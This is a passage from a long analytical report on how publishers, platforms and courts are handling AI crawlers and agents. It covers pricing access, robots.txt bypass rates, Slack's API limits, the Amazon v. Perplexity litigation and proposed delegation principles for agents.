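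Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace is closer to a shop, where publishers offer content and set the terms, and AI developers choose what to use in their answers and pay according to use. This saves small developers from negotiating with each publisher. Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive, told the Reuters Institute that Amazon was also trying a marketplace, whereas OpenAI appeared to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. A marketplace could therefore help publishers that OpenAI would not approach. However, Microsoft also makes the assistant Copilot, so it has an interest in low prices in the marketplace it runs.

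### The break-even price

The lowest price a publisher should accept for a call depends on what it would earn by refusing. Let r be the publisher's average revenue from a visit and c the cost of serving a call. Let d be the share of calls for which the reader would have visited the site if the publisher had refused. Let u be the share of calls that lead to a visit, for example when the reader clicks a link in the answer.

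If the publisher refuses a call, it earns d × r on average. If it sells the call at price p, it earns p + u × r − c. The break-even price makes the two equal:

p + u × r − c = d × r

p = (d − u) × r + c

As an illustration, suppose the Gazette earns $0.02 per visit and pays $0.0005 to serve a call. Refusing would keep a visit in 30 per cent of cases, and 2 per cent of calls lead to one. Then

p = (0.30 − 0.02) × $0.02 + $0.0005 = $0.0061

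or about six-tenths of a cent. Below that price, the Gazette does better by refusing.

The share d depends mostly on how easily an assistant can find the same information elsewhere. If the Gazette refuses to supply the weather forecast, the assistant gets it from another site and the reader never notices. But if the Gazette withholds the only record of a council vote, many readers will have to come to its site. Only d changes in the table.

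| Illustrative content | d | Break-even price per call |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast that many sites carry | 0.03 | $0.0007 |
| Typical Gazette article | 0.30 | $0.0061 |
| Council records that only the Gazette has | 0.80 | $0.0161 |

The break-even price is a minimum, and bargaining power determines how much more the publisher can get. The weather page's publisher loses little by selling but has little power to raise the price, because the buyer can go elsewhere. The council records have a high break-even price, but the buyer may pay far more than that because it has no substitute. Der Spiegel's head of AI described this same advantage of exclusive data.

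A publisher that only breaks even on each call earns nothing extra to fund its newsroom. Suppose assistants call the Gazette's archive ten million times a year and its newsroom costs $1 million a year. At $0.0061 a call, the Gazette receives $61,000, of which $56,000 makes up for lost visits and $5,000 covers servers, so it is no better off than if it had refused every call. At one cent a call, it gains $39,000, less than 4 per cent of the newsroom's cost.

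The break-even price can also fall while the cost of journalism stays the same. If people get used to asking assistants, fewer of them will come to the Gazette's site when it refuses a call. If d drops from 0.30 to 0.05, the break-even price drops from $0.0061 to $0.0011. The Gazette would then be right to accept a price it should have refused a few years earlier, although it would be poorer than before.

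The calculation leaves out some effects of refusing a machine access. PPC Land reports that research from Rutgers and Wharton, revised in April 2026, found that news publishers lost about 7 per cent of weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers in robots.txt. This appears to be a later version of the Zhao and Berman study, whose earlier estimate was 23 per cent. If a publisher also loses other visits by refusing one machine, it should accept a lower price. The formula also fits training badly, because training a model on an article doesn't replace any particular visit at that moment.

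### How the break-even price compares with real ones

Few actual prices are public. Cloudflare's *Crawl pages* documentation gives an example charge of one cent a page, and Lohe suggests "a few cents" for a web search. Both are above the Gazette's break-even price, but they are illustrations, not market rates.

One cent per crawl can also be too little if the AI company keeps the page and reuses it. If the company crawls the tram article once and uses it in 1,000 answers, the Gazette loses $0.0056 on each answer, or $5.60 in all, and would have to charge that much for the crawl to break even. This is a good reason for publishers to prefer payment per use.

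For comparison, a Microsoft Web IQ search that returned ten web results cost 0.7 cents in the November test described earlier, or 0.07 cents per result. The Gazette's break-even price for one article is nearly nine times as high. An AI company that can answer well enough from ordinary search results therefore has little reason to pay the Gazette, unless the article contains something the results don't.

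According to TollBit figures reported by Digiday, European publishers received one visit from an AI app for every 179 visits by AI bots in the first half of 2026. That is about 0.6 per cent, well below the 2 per cent in the example. Using it for u raises the Gazette's break-even price only from $0.0061 to $0.0064, because clicks at these levels are worth very little. The price depends much more on d, which nobody can measure from server logs.

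### What publishers have earned so far

Most of the AI revenue that publishers have reported comes from contracts with large technology companies. In a *Media Briefing* on first-quarter 2026 results, Digiday reported that deals signed with Meta in December 2025 were starting to bring some publishers meaningful income for the first time. The publishers did not give exact figures for AI revenue but included it in broader categories.

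| First quarter of 2026 | Revenue category that includes licensing | Change on a year earlier | Advertising revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA Today Co. | $33.75 million | +125.6% | Digital advertising down 3% to $80.9 million |
| People Inc. | $40.7 million | +26% | Display advertising down 1% to $150.5 million |
| The New York Times | $45.2 million | +12.7% | Digital advertising up 32% to $93 million |

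USA Today Co.'s revenue in the category that includes licensing grew by about $19 million that quarter, while its digital advertising revenue fell by about $2.5 million. Licensing may well have more than made up for the fall in advertising, but the category also includes syndication and commissions on sales. The company's finance chief also warned that AI revenue would vary and had been especially strong that quarter. People Inc. credited its growth mainly to Meta, but also to Apple News+ and syndication. The New York Times, which has a deal with Amazon, did not attribute its growth to AI.

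A comparison with the previous year also leaves out earlier losses. Barry Diller, chairman of People Inc.'s parent company, said it had lost 65 per cent of its referral traffic from Google. Daniel Kurnos, an analyst at The Benchmark Company, thought it was too early to tell whether licensing would work as the publishers hoped.

These are large companies with lawyers and well-known titles, so their results are a poor guide to what the Gazette could earn. Cloudflare's review *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, lists more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. Pay per crawl had been running for a year by then, but the review doesn't state how much it had paid out in total. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear concede that companies still negotiate most licences one by one, and that licensing is unlikely to replace all the revenue publishers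 have lost.

Promises of shared revenue are also hard to check. In August 2025, the AI search company Perplexity set aside $42.5 million for publishers whose articles people and agents used in its browser, Comet. For another *Media Briefing*, Digiday asked eight publishers in Perplexity's existing programme what they had earned. Five declined to answer and two did not respond in time. ProRata, which puts AI search boxes on publishers' sites, promises them half the advertising revenue. It had agreements with over 200 companies when the Reuters Institute wrote about it.

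Cloudflare's chief executive says OpenAI has started paying for hints that tell its crawler when pages have changed (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*). Conroy says more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots fetches pages that haven't changed, so such hints can save both sides money. But these payments are for information about pages, not for the articles themselves.

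### Why pay when scraping works?

All these schemes face the problem the Tow Center identified, that AI companies have little reason to pay for content they can take for free. A company will compare a publisher's price with the cost of scraping, including the risk that the publisher blocks it or sues. If it can still scrape the Gazette's page for a fraction of a cent, it won't pay the Gazette's price, even if that price is fair.

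TollBit's data suggests that many AI bots still fetch pages that sites have asked them not to. In the second quarter of 2025, 13.26 per cent of AI bots' requests went to pages that robots.txt disallowed, according to TollBit's *State of the AI Bots*. Digiday reported that the share had reached 30 per cent by the fourth quarter, and 42 per cent for OpenAI's ChatGPT-User.

PPC Land reports that in the first half of 2026, about 15 per cent of the page-fetching agents that TollBit identified on European sites reached pages the sites had disallowed. The earlier figures counted requests from all AI bots, so the lower figure doesn't show that the problem halved. ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and Youbot each reached disallowed pages on nearly half the European sites that had named them in robots.txt.

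Not all of these visits violate the bot operator's stated policy. OpenAI and Perplexity both say robots.txt may not apply when a user has asked for a page. Google says its user-triggered programs generally ignore the file, while Anthropic says all three of its bots obey it. TollBit counts every request to a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the operator's policy. It also sells the paywalls that would stop these bots, so it benefits if publishers find the numbers alarming.

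AI bots are visiting sites more often and sending fewer people back. On European sites, bot visits per referral rose from 150 in the first quarter of 2026 to 227 in the second, according to Digiday's report on the TollBit data. AI apps supplied only 0.05 per cent of visits from outside sources in Europe and 0.16 per cent in North America. TollBit had also found that click-through rates were falling at the end of 2025 for publishers with AI licensing deals, so a licence doesn't seem to protect a publisher's traffic.

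A block at the network is harder to ignore than a refusal in robots.txt. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked training crawlers and agents, but not search crawlers, from pages with advertisements on sites new to its network. Neil Vogel, the chief executive of People Inc., told investors that blocking had led to "very productive discussions" with many AI companies, but notably not Google. Weiss and colleagues also say that scarcity gives publishers leverage. Both have reasons to present blocking as a success, but the logic is sound and matches the formula, since a publisher can charge only if its refusal has an effect.

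Publishers still cannot easily refuse Google. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare said that for customers who chose to block training, it would also block crawlers that combine search and training, such as Googlebot. Weiss and colleagues put Google's share of referral traffic at about 88 per cent, so a publisher that took this option could lose far more than it might earn from licences.

Blocking a known bot doesn't stop scrapers that hide their identity either. According to Digiday, publishers complain that outside firms now collect their articles and resell them to AI companies without passing on any of the money. An AI company that buys the Gazette's articles from such a firm can obey the Gazette's robots.txt and still not pay the Gazette.

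### Bargaining together

If only the Gazette refuses an assistant, the assistant can often use a competitor's report of the same event, but if every newspaper in the country refuses, the reader may have to visit one of them. Acting together therefore raises d, which raises both the break-even price and the publishers' bargaining power.

Denmark has gone furthest. The Danish Press Publications Collective Management Organisation (DPCMO) represents almost the entire Danish news industry, including the public broadcaster. It has interim agreements with Google, Bing and three smaller search engines for the short extracts in search results, although it still disagrees with Google about what the extracts are worth. Neither DPCMO nor any individual Danish publisher has an agreement with OpenAI.

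Its chief executive, Karen Rønde, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI and Google do not dispute having trained on Danish articles but refuse to pay. The organisation announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in February 2026. By staying united, Danish publishers have kept OpenAI from picking one partner and ignoring the rest, but they have also gone without the money that some foreign competitors receive. Whether this was worth it depends largely on the outcome of the lawsuit.

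Standards for Publisher Usage Rights (SPUR), a coalition founded by British media organisations including the BBC, the Financial Times and the Guardian, asks less of its members, who remain free to make their own deals. It develops shared technical standards and a licensing framework. Digiday describes SPUR's Content Telemetry Framework as an attempt to make AI companies' use of content visible so that publishers can charge for it. That would help with the weakness of Pay Per Use, which is that the buyer counts the uses. But SPUR can't stop a member from accepting a low price, and an AI company could still sign deals with one or two large publishers and do without the others.

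Governments could change the incentives more directly. Australia has proposed a 2.25 per cent tax on major technology platforms that don't make commercial deals with news publishers. A platform would have to pay either the government or publishers, even if it could scrape all their content. As with private licences, though, large publishers may get most of the deals.

### The case against tolls

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, argued in June 2026 that restrictions on automated access themselves threaten the open web. Journalists use scraping to investigate discrimination, security researchers use it to find flaws, and the Internet Archive uses it to preserve pages. Price comparison sites and tools for people with disabilities also depend on it.

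The EFF objects to two efforts at the IETF, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. One would let websites state in robots.txt that they don't want AI systems to use their pages, and the EFF warns that such statements could become legally binding in some countries. The other is Web Bot Auth, the identification method behind pay per crawl. The EFF supports using it against bots that overload websites, but worries that sites will admit only an approved list of identified bots and shut out competitors, critics and anyone who hasn't paid.

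Even a low price can have this effect. At one cent a page, a researcher who needs a million pages would pay $10,000, and a new search company that wants to index ten billion would pay $100 million. Google and OpenAI could afford that, but most newcomers couldn't. A toll meant to make AI companies pay could protect the largest of them from competition. It would also give more power to Cloudflare, which checks the bots' identities and already sets the default rules for many sites.

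Publishers reply that free access was part of a bargain that no longer holds. Doug Leeds, a cofounder of RSL, compares AI scraping with Napster, the file-sharing service that gave people a better way to get music but paid musicians nothing. He thinks such a service destroys the industry it depends on. Pay per crawl also lets publishers exempt good uses, for example by admitting the Internet Archive for free while charging OpenAI. A signature makes this safer, because a commercial scraper can't simply claim to be the archive.

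Both sides have a point, and they disagree mostly about what publishers would do without tolls. Tolls make the web less open if the pages would otherwise stay open to everyone, but if publishers would otherwise require a login, a toll that applies only to machines keeps the pages open to human readers. Recent events support both views. Publishers were already closing pages before tolls existed, but Digiday reports that 20 large news organisations have joined an effort to limit how Common Crawl, a web archive that AI companies use for training, stores their content. Academic researchers also use Common Crawl and may lose material, although the dispute is not about them.

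Exemptions also depend on each publisher's goodwill. An established archive can ask Cloudflare's largest customers for free access, but a student with a home-made crawler can't write to 10,000 websites. A common exemption for research and archiving, applied by default, would address much of the EFF's concern, though somebody would still have to decide who counts as a researcher.

### The "Agent-First Web"

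Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, propose a way for free and paid content to coexist. Their principle is that an agent should have the same access as the person it represents. It would attach a few extra headers to each request, stating which agent it is, whether its user is anonymous or a subscriber, and what it wants the content for. The site would then respond according to the answers:

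- **An anonymous person's agent** can read public pages for free, up to a limit on how fast it makes requests.
- **A subscriber's agent** can read what the subscriber has paid for, using a token linked to her account.
- **A training crawler** needs a licence with negotiated terms.
- **A malicious bot** gets blocked because of what it does, not because it is a machine.

The proposal also measures subscriptions in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads, instead of page views. A subscription to the Gazette might include a million tokens a month, enough for more than 600 articles of 1,500 tokens each.

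This suits subscription publishers. Politico's server already does something similar through MCP. The free tier also partly answers the EFF's objection, because an agent would not have to pay to read a public page.

Publishers that rely on advertising would do worse. In the earlier example, the Gazette would lose $0.0061 on every free call, and a rate limit would only cap the number of calls. Bandara and colleagues reject charging for every query because they think an agent's obligations should match its user's. But an ad-funded page depends on the user's attention, which the agent doesn't provide.

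The headers would also have to be true. Bandara and colleagues want agents to sign their identity cryptographically, which would make it harder for one company's agent to pose as another's. But a signature can't prove that an agent reading "for personal use" won't pass the text on to a training set. Southern reports that Cloudflare's chief executive expects sites to charge agents less when they explain their visits. The discount could encourage honesty, but it would also give operators a reason to have their agents invent a good explanation. The signatures also rely on a registry of agent operators, so an independent developer would again need someone's approval to be recognised.

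## Slack and Amazon: owners who restrict what agents may reach

Some owners would rather block certain machines, or admit them only through an interface the owner controls, than charge them for access. Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service, announced an MCP server in May 2025 and on the same day sharply limited how fast many outside apps could copy messages. Amazon went to court to keep a browser agent out of its customers' accounts.

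### Slack's new limits

An AI company can answer questions about a firm's Slack messages in two ways. It can copy all the messages into its own index in advance, or it can ask Slack to search them whenever someone has a question. Slack made the first way impractical for many companies by lowering the limits on two API functions that apps use to read messages. Slack's *Secure Data Connectivity for the Modern AI Era* (2025) sets out the rules for different kinds of app:

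| Kind of app | Limit on reading messages |
|---|---|
| Sold or distributed outside Slack's Marketplace | 15 messages per request, one request a minute |
| Listed in the Marketplace after a review by Slack | The earlier, higher limits |
| Built by a customer for its own use | No new restriction |

At 15 messages a minute, an app can read 21,600 messages a day with each function, or 43,200 with both. If a firm's 5,000 employees each send 20 messages a day, they produce 100,000 a day, so an outside copy of its messages would fall further behind every week.

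The low limit affects companies that sell an app to Slack's customers without Slack's approval. Slack also declared the Marketplace the only proper place to sell such apps, and tightened its rules on how apps may store, use and share messages. An approved app avoids the low limit, but it might not be allowed to keep a permanent copy of messages.

Slack's stated reason was to prevent "bulk exfiltration of data by unvetted third-party applications". The risk is real, because if an employee deletes a message or loses access to a private channel, an outside copy may not reflect the change, whereas a search of Slack itself can check her permissions each time. But the rule also benefits Salesforce, which sells its own AI agents and now decides which competitors can read its customers' messages at a useful speed. Large customers can get around this by building their own apps, which small firms without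 programmers can't do.

As a replacement, Slack offered its MCP server and a search API that finds messages without copying them all. Slack promised the server for the summer of 2025, but Unblocked's *Slack MCP* dates its general release to 17 February 2026. The server's search tools run on the new API, as Hernandez (2026) explains in *Building Context-Aware Slack Agents with MCP Server and Real-time Search (RTS) API*. The customer's administrator has to approve the connection, and Slack limits how often an assistant can use each tool.

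A search is enough for a question such as "What did we decide about the Leeds office?" It works less well for "Which complaints have become more common this year?", because a proper answer requires reading thousands of messages, including ones that match no obvious search term. Slack also controls how results are ranked, so an outside company can't offer its customers a better search of their own messages.

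### Twitter, Reddit and the drawbridges

The technology writer Drew Breunig argued in *The Drawbridges Come Up* (2025) that platforms tend to restrict outside access once they have power. A growing platform offers outside developers a simple API because they bring it features and users. Once a few platforms dominate, they add access controls and prices, and allow apps that support the platform but not ones that compete with it. His main example is Twitter, which in 2012 limited each outside app for reading and posting tweets to 100,000 users and later cut such apps off completely. Reddit began charging for its API in 2023, and several popular apps closed because they could not afford the fees.

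Both companies depended on advertising, and people who read posts in an outside app might never see the ads. AI gave Reddit another reason to restrict access, because the company could now sell users' posts to AI companies. According to Techdirt's *We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI*, Reddit told the Internet Archive that it would block the archive's crawler, since AI companies could get the posts from the archive without paying.

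Breunig's account doesn't rule out better motives for restricting access. Facebook restricted its API in 2018 after an app collected data on millions of people for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and the public blamed Facebook as well as the app. The same restriction can protect users and weaken competitors, so outsiders often can't tell which purpose mattered more.

An open protocol does not change these incentives by itself. MCP makes an interface easier to offer, but it doesn't require the owner to offer one, to include everything in it or to keep it running. It may also make an interface easier to withdraw. Removing a function from an ordinary API breaks the programs that rely on it, and their developers complain. If an owner removes a tool from an MCP server, the assistant fetches the new list and the model works with the remaining tools, so users may not notice the change.

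Pressure from customers is more likely to keep interfaces open. Slack's customers pay for the service and want their assistants to work with it, which gives Slack a reason to keep some access open. Grimnes's hope that closed products will lose business applies here, although a firm with ten years of messages in Slack can't leave easily. Twitter had less reason to respond to its users, because most of them paid nothing and an outside app could cost it advertising income. Breunig's pattern therefore seems most likely to recur where an owner depends on advertising or sells an AI product that competes with the apps it lets in.

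Owners must also deal with agents that don't use the official interface. Unblocked mentions an unofficial MCP server for Slack that can use the login token from a person's browser, so its requests may look to Slack much like that person's own. Browser agents raise the same problem on any website with a login, and Amazon brought one of the first lawsuits about it.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity released its Comet browser in 2025 with an optional agent called the Assistant, which can shop for the user. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, the appeals court's opinion in the case, describes how it works. In simplified form, the steps are:

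1. A customer who has logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to find a kettle.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it from her computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on what to do next.
4. The browser on her computer follows them and requests the next page from Amazon.

Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its shop, and it repeated this afterwards. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a short text called a user-agent string. A string that revealed when the Assistant was active would have let Amazon block it, but Perplexity chose not to use one. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

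Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon has to show that the company intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information, and that this caused losses of at least $5,000 in a year. Amazon said it had spent much more than that on detecting and blocking Comet.

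In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept the Assistant out of customers' accounts until the case ended. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On this reasoning, the website's owner must agree as well as the customer. Chesney had indicated at the hearing that it was a close call. Kieran McCarthy (2026), a lawyer who writes about scraping, recalls in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that he called her decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to agents.

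The injunction never took effect, because the courts suspended it during the appeal, according to Ballard Spahr (2026), a law firm. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals cancelled it. Judge Milan Smith's opinion held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers in the first place, and did not decide whose authorisation counts. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the Assistant is only a tool. The customer uses it to access Amazon's site, and Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.

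The court was also cautious because the CFAA is mainly a criminal law. If Perplexity's access to Amazon violated it, customers who used the Assistant might be guilty of helping, and Smith thought it unlikely that Congress had intended that.

An older case shows how narrow the ruling is. Power Ventures ran a site that combined its users' contacts from several social networks and, with their consent, caused messages to be sent on Facebook. The same appeals court held it liable in 2016 because it continued after Facebook told it to stop. In the Perplexity case, the court found that the facts differed from those in Power Ventures but left that decision in place. The law firm WSGR therefore advises makers of agents to avoid direct connections between their own systems and other companies' websites. An AI company could face a much greater legal risk if its agent runs in a browser on the company's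 servers than if it runs on the customer's laptop, even if the agent buys the same kettle.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" for agents (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The lawsuit continues in the lower court. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, which relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement concerns how Comet reaches Amazon, the accusation could matter a great deal, because the August ruling depended on that point. The court had also said explicitly that Amazon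 could still regulate access through the terms its customers accept.

### A block without a court order

Amazon can block an agent it recognises without going to court. On the evening of 20 September, it blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the product. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon gave security, privacy and transparency as its reasons.

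Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and seems to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, which it keeps in secure storage. According to Constantin, Amazon also objected that agents bypass its personalised recommendations. Bypassing them may make shopping worse for some customers, but others may use an agent because they don't want Amazon to choose what they see.

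The August ruling makes it harder to use hacking law against an agent like Comet, but it doesn't give agents a right to enter a website. Owners can still block agents technically, close customers' accounts or sue for breach of their terms. Contract claims have a weakness, because the conditions of use bind Amazon's customers most clearly, and a shop has little wish to punish people for buying from it.

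### Why browser agents matter for protocols

If an owner can exclude browser agents, a customer's assistant can reach the service only through the owner's official interface. A shop could then offer an MCP server that puts sponsored products first, leaves out past orders or works only with assistants whose makers pay a commission. As long as agents can also use the ordinary pages, the owner can't make the server much worse than the website, because agents would use the website instead.

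That limit on the owner's power is fairly weak. Browsing was slower and more expensive than MCP in the Mannheim experiment, so an agent might use a somewhat worse server rather than browse. If browser agents become cheaper, owners will be less able to set bad terms.

A newspaper's server is worth more if assistants can't get the articles another way, so a rule that admits a shopper's agent to Amazon could reduce what the fictional Northport Gazette earns from its own server. The result of the Amazon case might apply far beyond Amazon, and the appeals court received briefs from trade groups for retailers, airlines and news publishers, as well as from civil liberties groups and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

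Bishop (2026), in *Amazon's fight with Meta*, asks who will pay whom, whether the largest companies can settle on common terms, and whether people want software to shop for them. Owners lose little by excluding agents if few people do, but if many do, a shop that keeps agents out will lose sales to shops that let them in, and even Amazon may have to negotiate.

### The argument for delegation

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that these private conflicts should not settle the matter. The group, which includes the philosopher Seth Lazar, defends three principles:

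- **Delegation:** If a person may use a service, she should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent that acts for her. The agent gets no rights of its own and must stay within the task she gave it.
- **Transparency:** Platforms must disclose which agents they block and why. Agents must identify themselves and the person they represent. Where she could have read a page anonymously, the agent only has to show that somebody authorised it.
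- **Proportional restriction:** A platform may restrict agents only to address a concrete harm. The restriction must actually help, no milder measure may achieve the same aim, and its costs must not outweigh its benefits.

Pattison and colleagues base the first principle on the idea that an agent only exercises a right its user already has. They compare the agent to a relative who makes treatment decisions for a patient who can't make them herself. The relative needs no separate right, and a hospital that ignored the relative would be ignoring the patient. They also compare the agent to a browser, since websites shouldn't refuse people for choosing Firefox over Chrome.

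An obvious objection is that services often forbid customers to share an account with a friend. The paper replies that the friend might otherwise have bought her own subscription, while an agent would never have been a customer. But the company that makes the agent might have been one. Perplexity receives screenshots of pages from inside customers' accounts and gains users because its product can shop on Amazon. Banning Perplexity from using those screenshots for anything except the customer's task would partly answer the objection, but Amazon couldn't easily check whether Perplexity obeyed.

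The amount of use matters too, because publishers set subscription prices for people who read at human speed. A Gazette subscriber might read ten articles a day, but her agent could read 500 while preparing a report. She was always free to read all 500, but the Gazette set its price knowing that almost nobody would read that many.

Amazon compares agents like Muse to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Pattison and colleagues would agree with Amazon that Muse should identify itself, but they would let Amazon refuse it only if Amazon could show a concrete harm. Like a delivery app, Muse may put a single large company between a shop and millions of its customers, but it differs in using an account that the customer already has with the shop.

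The principles also depend on each other. Perplexity had a strong reason to conceal the Assistant, since Amazon would have blocked it as soon as it identified itself. But Amazon can't easily treat careful agents better than careless ones if none of them identify themselves. A duty to disclose will probably work only if agents that comply gain something, such as protection against blanket blocks.

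Bandara and colleagues, who propose the "Agent-First Web" discussed in the section on payment, reach a similar principle from the technical side. Pattison and colleagues add the duty to justify a block and would apply the same principles to business software. By that standard, Slack would have to explain why its limits on apps depend on whether it has listed them rather than on how safely they store messages.

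### Server load and fraud

Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. If 5 per cent of a site's visitors sent such agents instead, its traffic would nearly double (0.95 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95), which could leave a small site with a large bill.

American courts have previously accepted traffic as a reason to block automated access. In 2000, a court barred an auction comparison site from crawling eBay. The site's crawler produced about 1.5 per cent of eBay's daily traffic, and the court treated the crawling as trespass on eBay's servers. In 2003, however, California's Supreme Court rejected a similar claim by Intel over mass emails because they had neither damaged nor impaired its computers.

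The proportionality test would fall roughly between the two. An owner could slow agents down or charge them for extra pages, but could ban them only after showing that these measures had failed or couldn't work. A large shop could rarely show that, while a volunteer with one cheap server might do so easily. Still, requiring every such volunteer to document the harm would be a burden.

Fraud is a stronger ground for restriction, because one wrong purchase can cost more than thousands of page views. A thief with a stolen password can use an agent, and a malicious page might trick a legitimate agent into buying the wrong thing. Pattison and colleagues would accept evidence from safety tests as well as actual incidents, so a shop wouldn't have to wait for customers to lose money.

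Amazon's evidence did not persuade the appeals court. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. A shop could also reduce the danger without a ban, for example by asking customers to confirm each purchase on their phones. Requiring agents to identify themselves would help less against thieves, who would tell their agents to pose as ordinary customers.

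### Lost advertising and the ad blocker

Perplexity says Amazon wants to keep the Assistant out so that it can continue showing customers advertisements. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Perplexity's complaint about "the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards" shoppers with. Amazon's losses would be limited, because an agent that skips the sponsored products still buys something, whereas a newspaper that relies on advertising gets nothing from an agent's visit.

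Pattison and colleagues suggest that protecting advertising income may not be a legitimate reason to block agents. They argue that the law lets people use ad blockers, and that an agent that ignores advertisements has the same effect. By that reasoning, a blanket ban on agents would be as unjustified as a ban on browsers that hide banner ads.

The comparison with ad blockers only partly supports the delegation principle. People may use ad blockers, but websites may also refuse to show articles to those who do, and many ask readers to switch the blocker off. If agents are like ad blockers, people should be free to use them, but sites should also be able to turn them away. The delegation principle would require sites to let most agents in.

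Agents also take more away from a publisher than ad blockers do. Someone with an ad blocker still opens the Gazette's page, sees its name, may read a second article and may one day subscribe. An agent can fetch the text without the reader ever seeing the page. A publisher can tolerate a minority of readers who block ads as long as the others fund the newsroom, but too few are left to fund it if most readers send agents.

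The paper partly concedes the point. It offers no complete plan for funding the web, but predicts that licences, charges for crawling and small payments by agents will replace some of the lost income. If those come too slowly, the proportionality principle would, according to the paper, permit "cost-based restrictions". The paper doesn't specify whether lost advertising counts as a cost. If it does, most free news sites could restrict agents. Otherwise, the principle would require them to give away articles funded by advertising. Charging agents seems to fit the paper's own test best, because it is milder than blocking them.

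### One page or a million

Techdirt, a technology blog that has long campaigned for an open internet, distinguishes scraping a site in bulk from reading one page at a user's request. As an example, its writer describes asking an AI tool to check his finished article against the sources, which he has already read. The tool won't read pages from some news sites, including The New York Times, even though he isn't training a model.

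Techdirt criticises Cloudflare for ignoring this difference. In 2025, Cloudflare set up new websites whose robots.txt files disallowed all bots, then asked Perplexity about them and got detailed answers. Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using disguised crawlers. Techdirt saw the test as showing a tool fetching a page that a user had asked about, as any browser would. It warns that if sites are allowed to block every tool that reads a page for someone, they could also block the software that reads pages aloud to blind people.

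The distinction between crawlers and user-directed agents makes most sense for training and server load. Training crawlers produced up to 32 times as much traffic as user-directed agents in 2025, according to Cloudflare data cited by Pattison and colleagues, so a site could block most AI traffic and still admit users' agents. Slack made a similar distinction when it restricted bulk copying but offered a search for individual questions, although it allows that search only through its own interface.

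The distinction does little to prevent lost visits. If a million readers each ask an assistant to fetch one page, the publisher may lose a million visits. The publisher also cannot see whether the AI company deletes each page afterwards or keeps it to answer other people's questions. If the company keeps enough pages, it builds up a bulk copy through single requests.

Perhaps the purpose of the visit is a better guide than the number of pages. Techdirt's fact-checking doesn't replace a visit, because the writer has already been to the site. A summary does replace one if the reader would otherwise have opened the article. A publisher can't distinguish these cases from the request alone, which is another reason for agents to state their purpose, though some would lie.

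### What a law could require

Pattison and colleagues think the US Federal Trade Commission could already act on part of this, because it can take action against companies that mislead their customers. A service that sells full access while secretly slowing or blocking customers' agents might be doing that. Amazon would probably avoid the problem, since it told Muse users plainly what was happening. A right of access would need a new law, because the Supreme Court has held that companies generally have no duty to help their competitors.

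Senator Mark Warner has drafted a possible starting point, the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, or AI AGENT Act. Pattison and colleagues describe their work as very close to it. Warner released the text on 29 June 2026 as a discussion draft, which invites comments before a senator formally introduces a bill, so it has no legal force. Courts may well act before Congress does, starting with whether Amazon's conditions of use can stop a company whose software Amazon's customers chose to run.

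## Wikipedia and Stack Overflow: sites that depend on volunteers

Wikipedia relies on public donations and largely volunteer editors (Pew Research Center, 2026), so when it loses a visitor, it may lose a future contributor. It doesn't lose a sale, because it shows no advertisements, is free to read and lets anyone copy its articles. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions for free, sells advertising, but volunteers write all the content that appears beside it.

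### The contributor loop

The worry about such sites is that AI answers set off a loop:

1. People look something up and arrive at the site, usually through a search engine.
2. A few of them go on to write, correct, answer or donate.
3. Their work improves the site and gives search engines and AI models more to draw on.
4. Search engines and models answer more questions themselves, so fewer people visit.
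5. Fewer visitors become contributors, so the site and the models get less new knowledge.

This loop existed before chatbots. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) cites earlier work on the "paradox of re-use", in which Google used Wikipedia's facts in its information boxes, so people had less need to visit Wikipedia.

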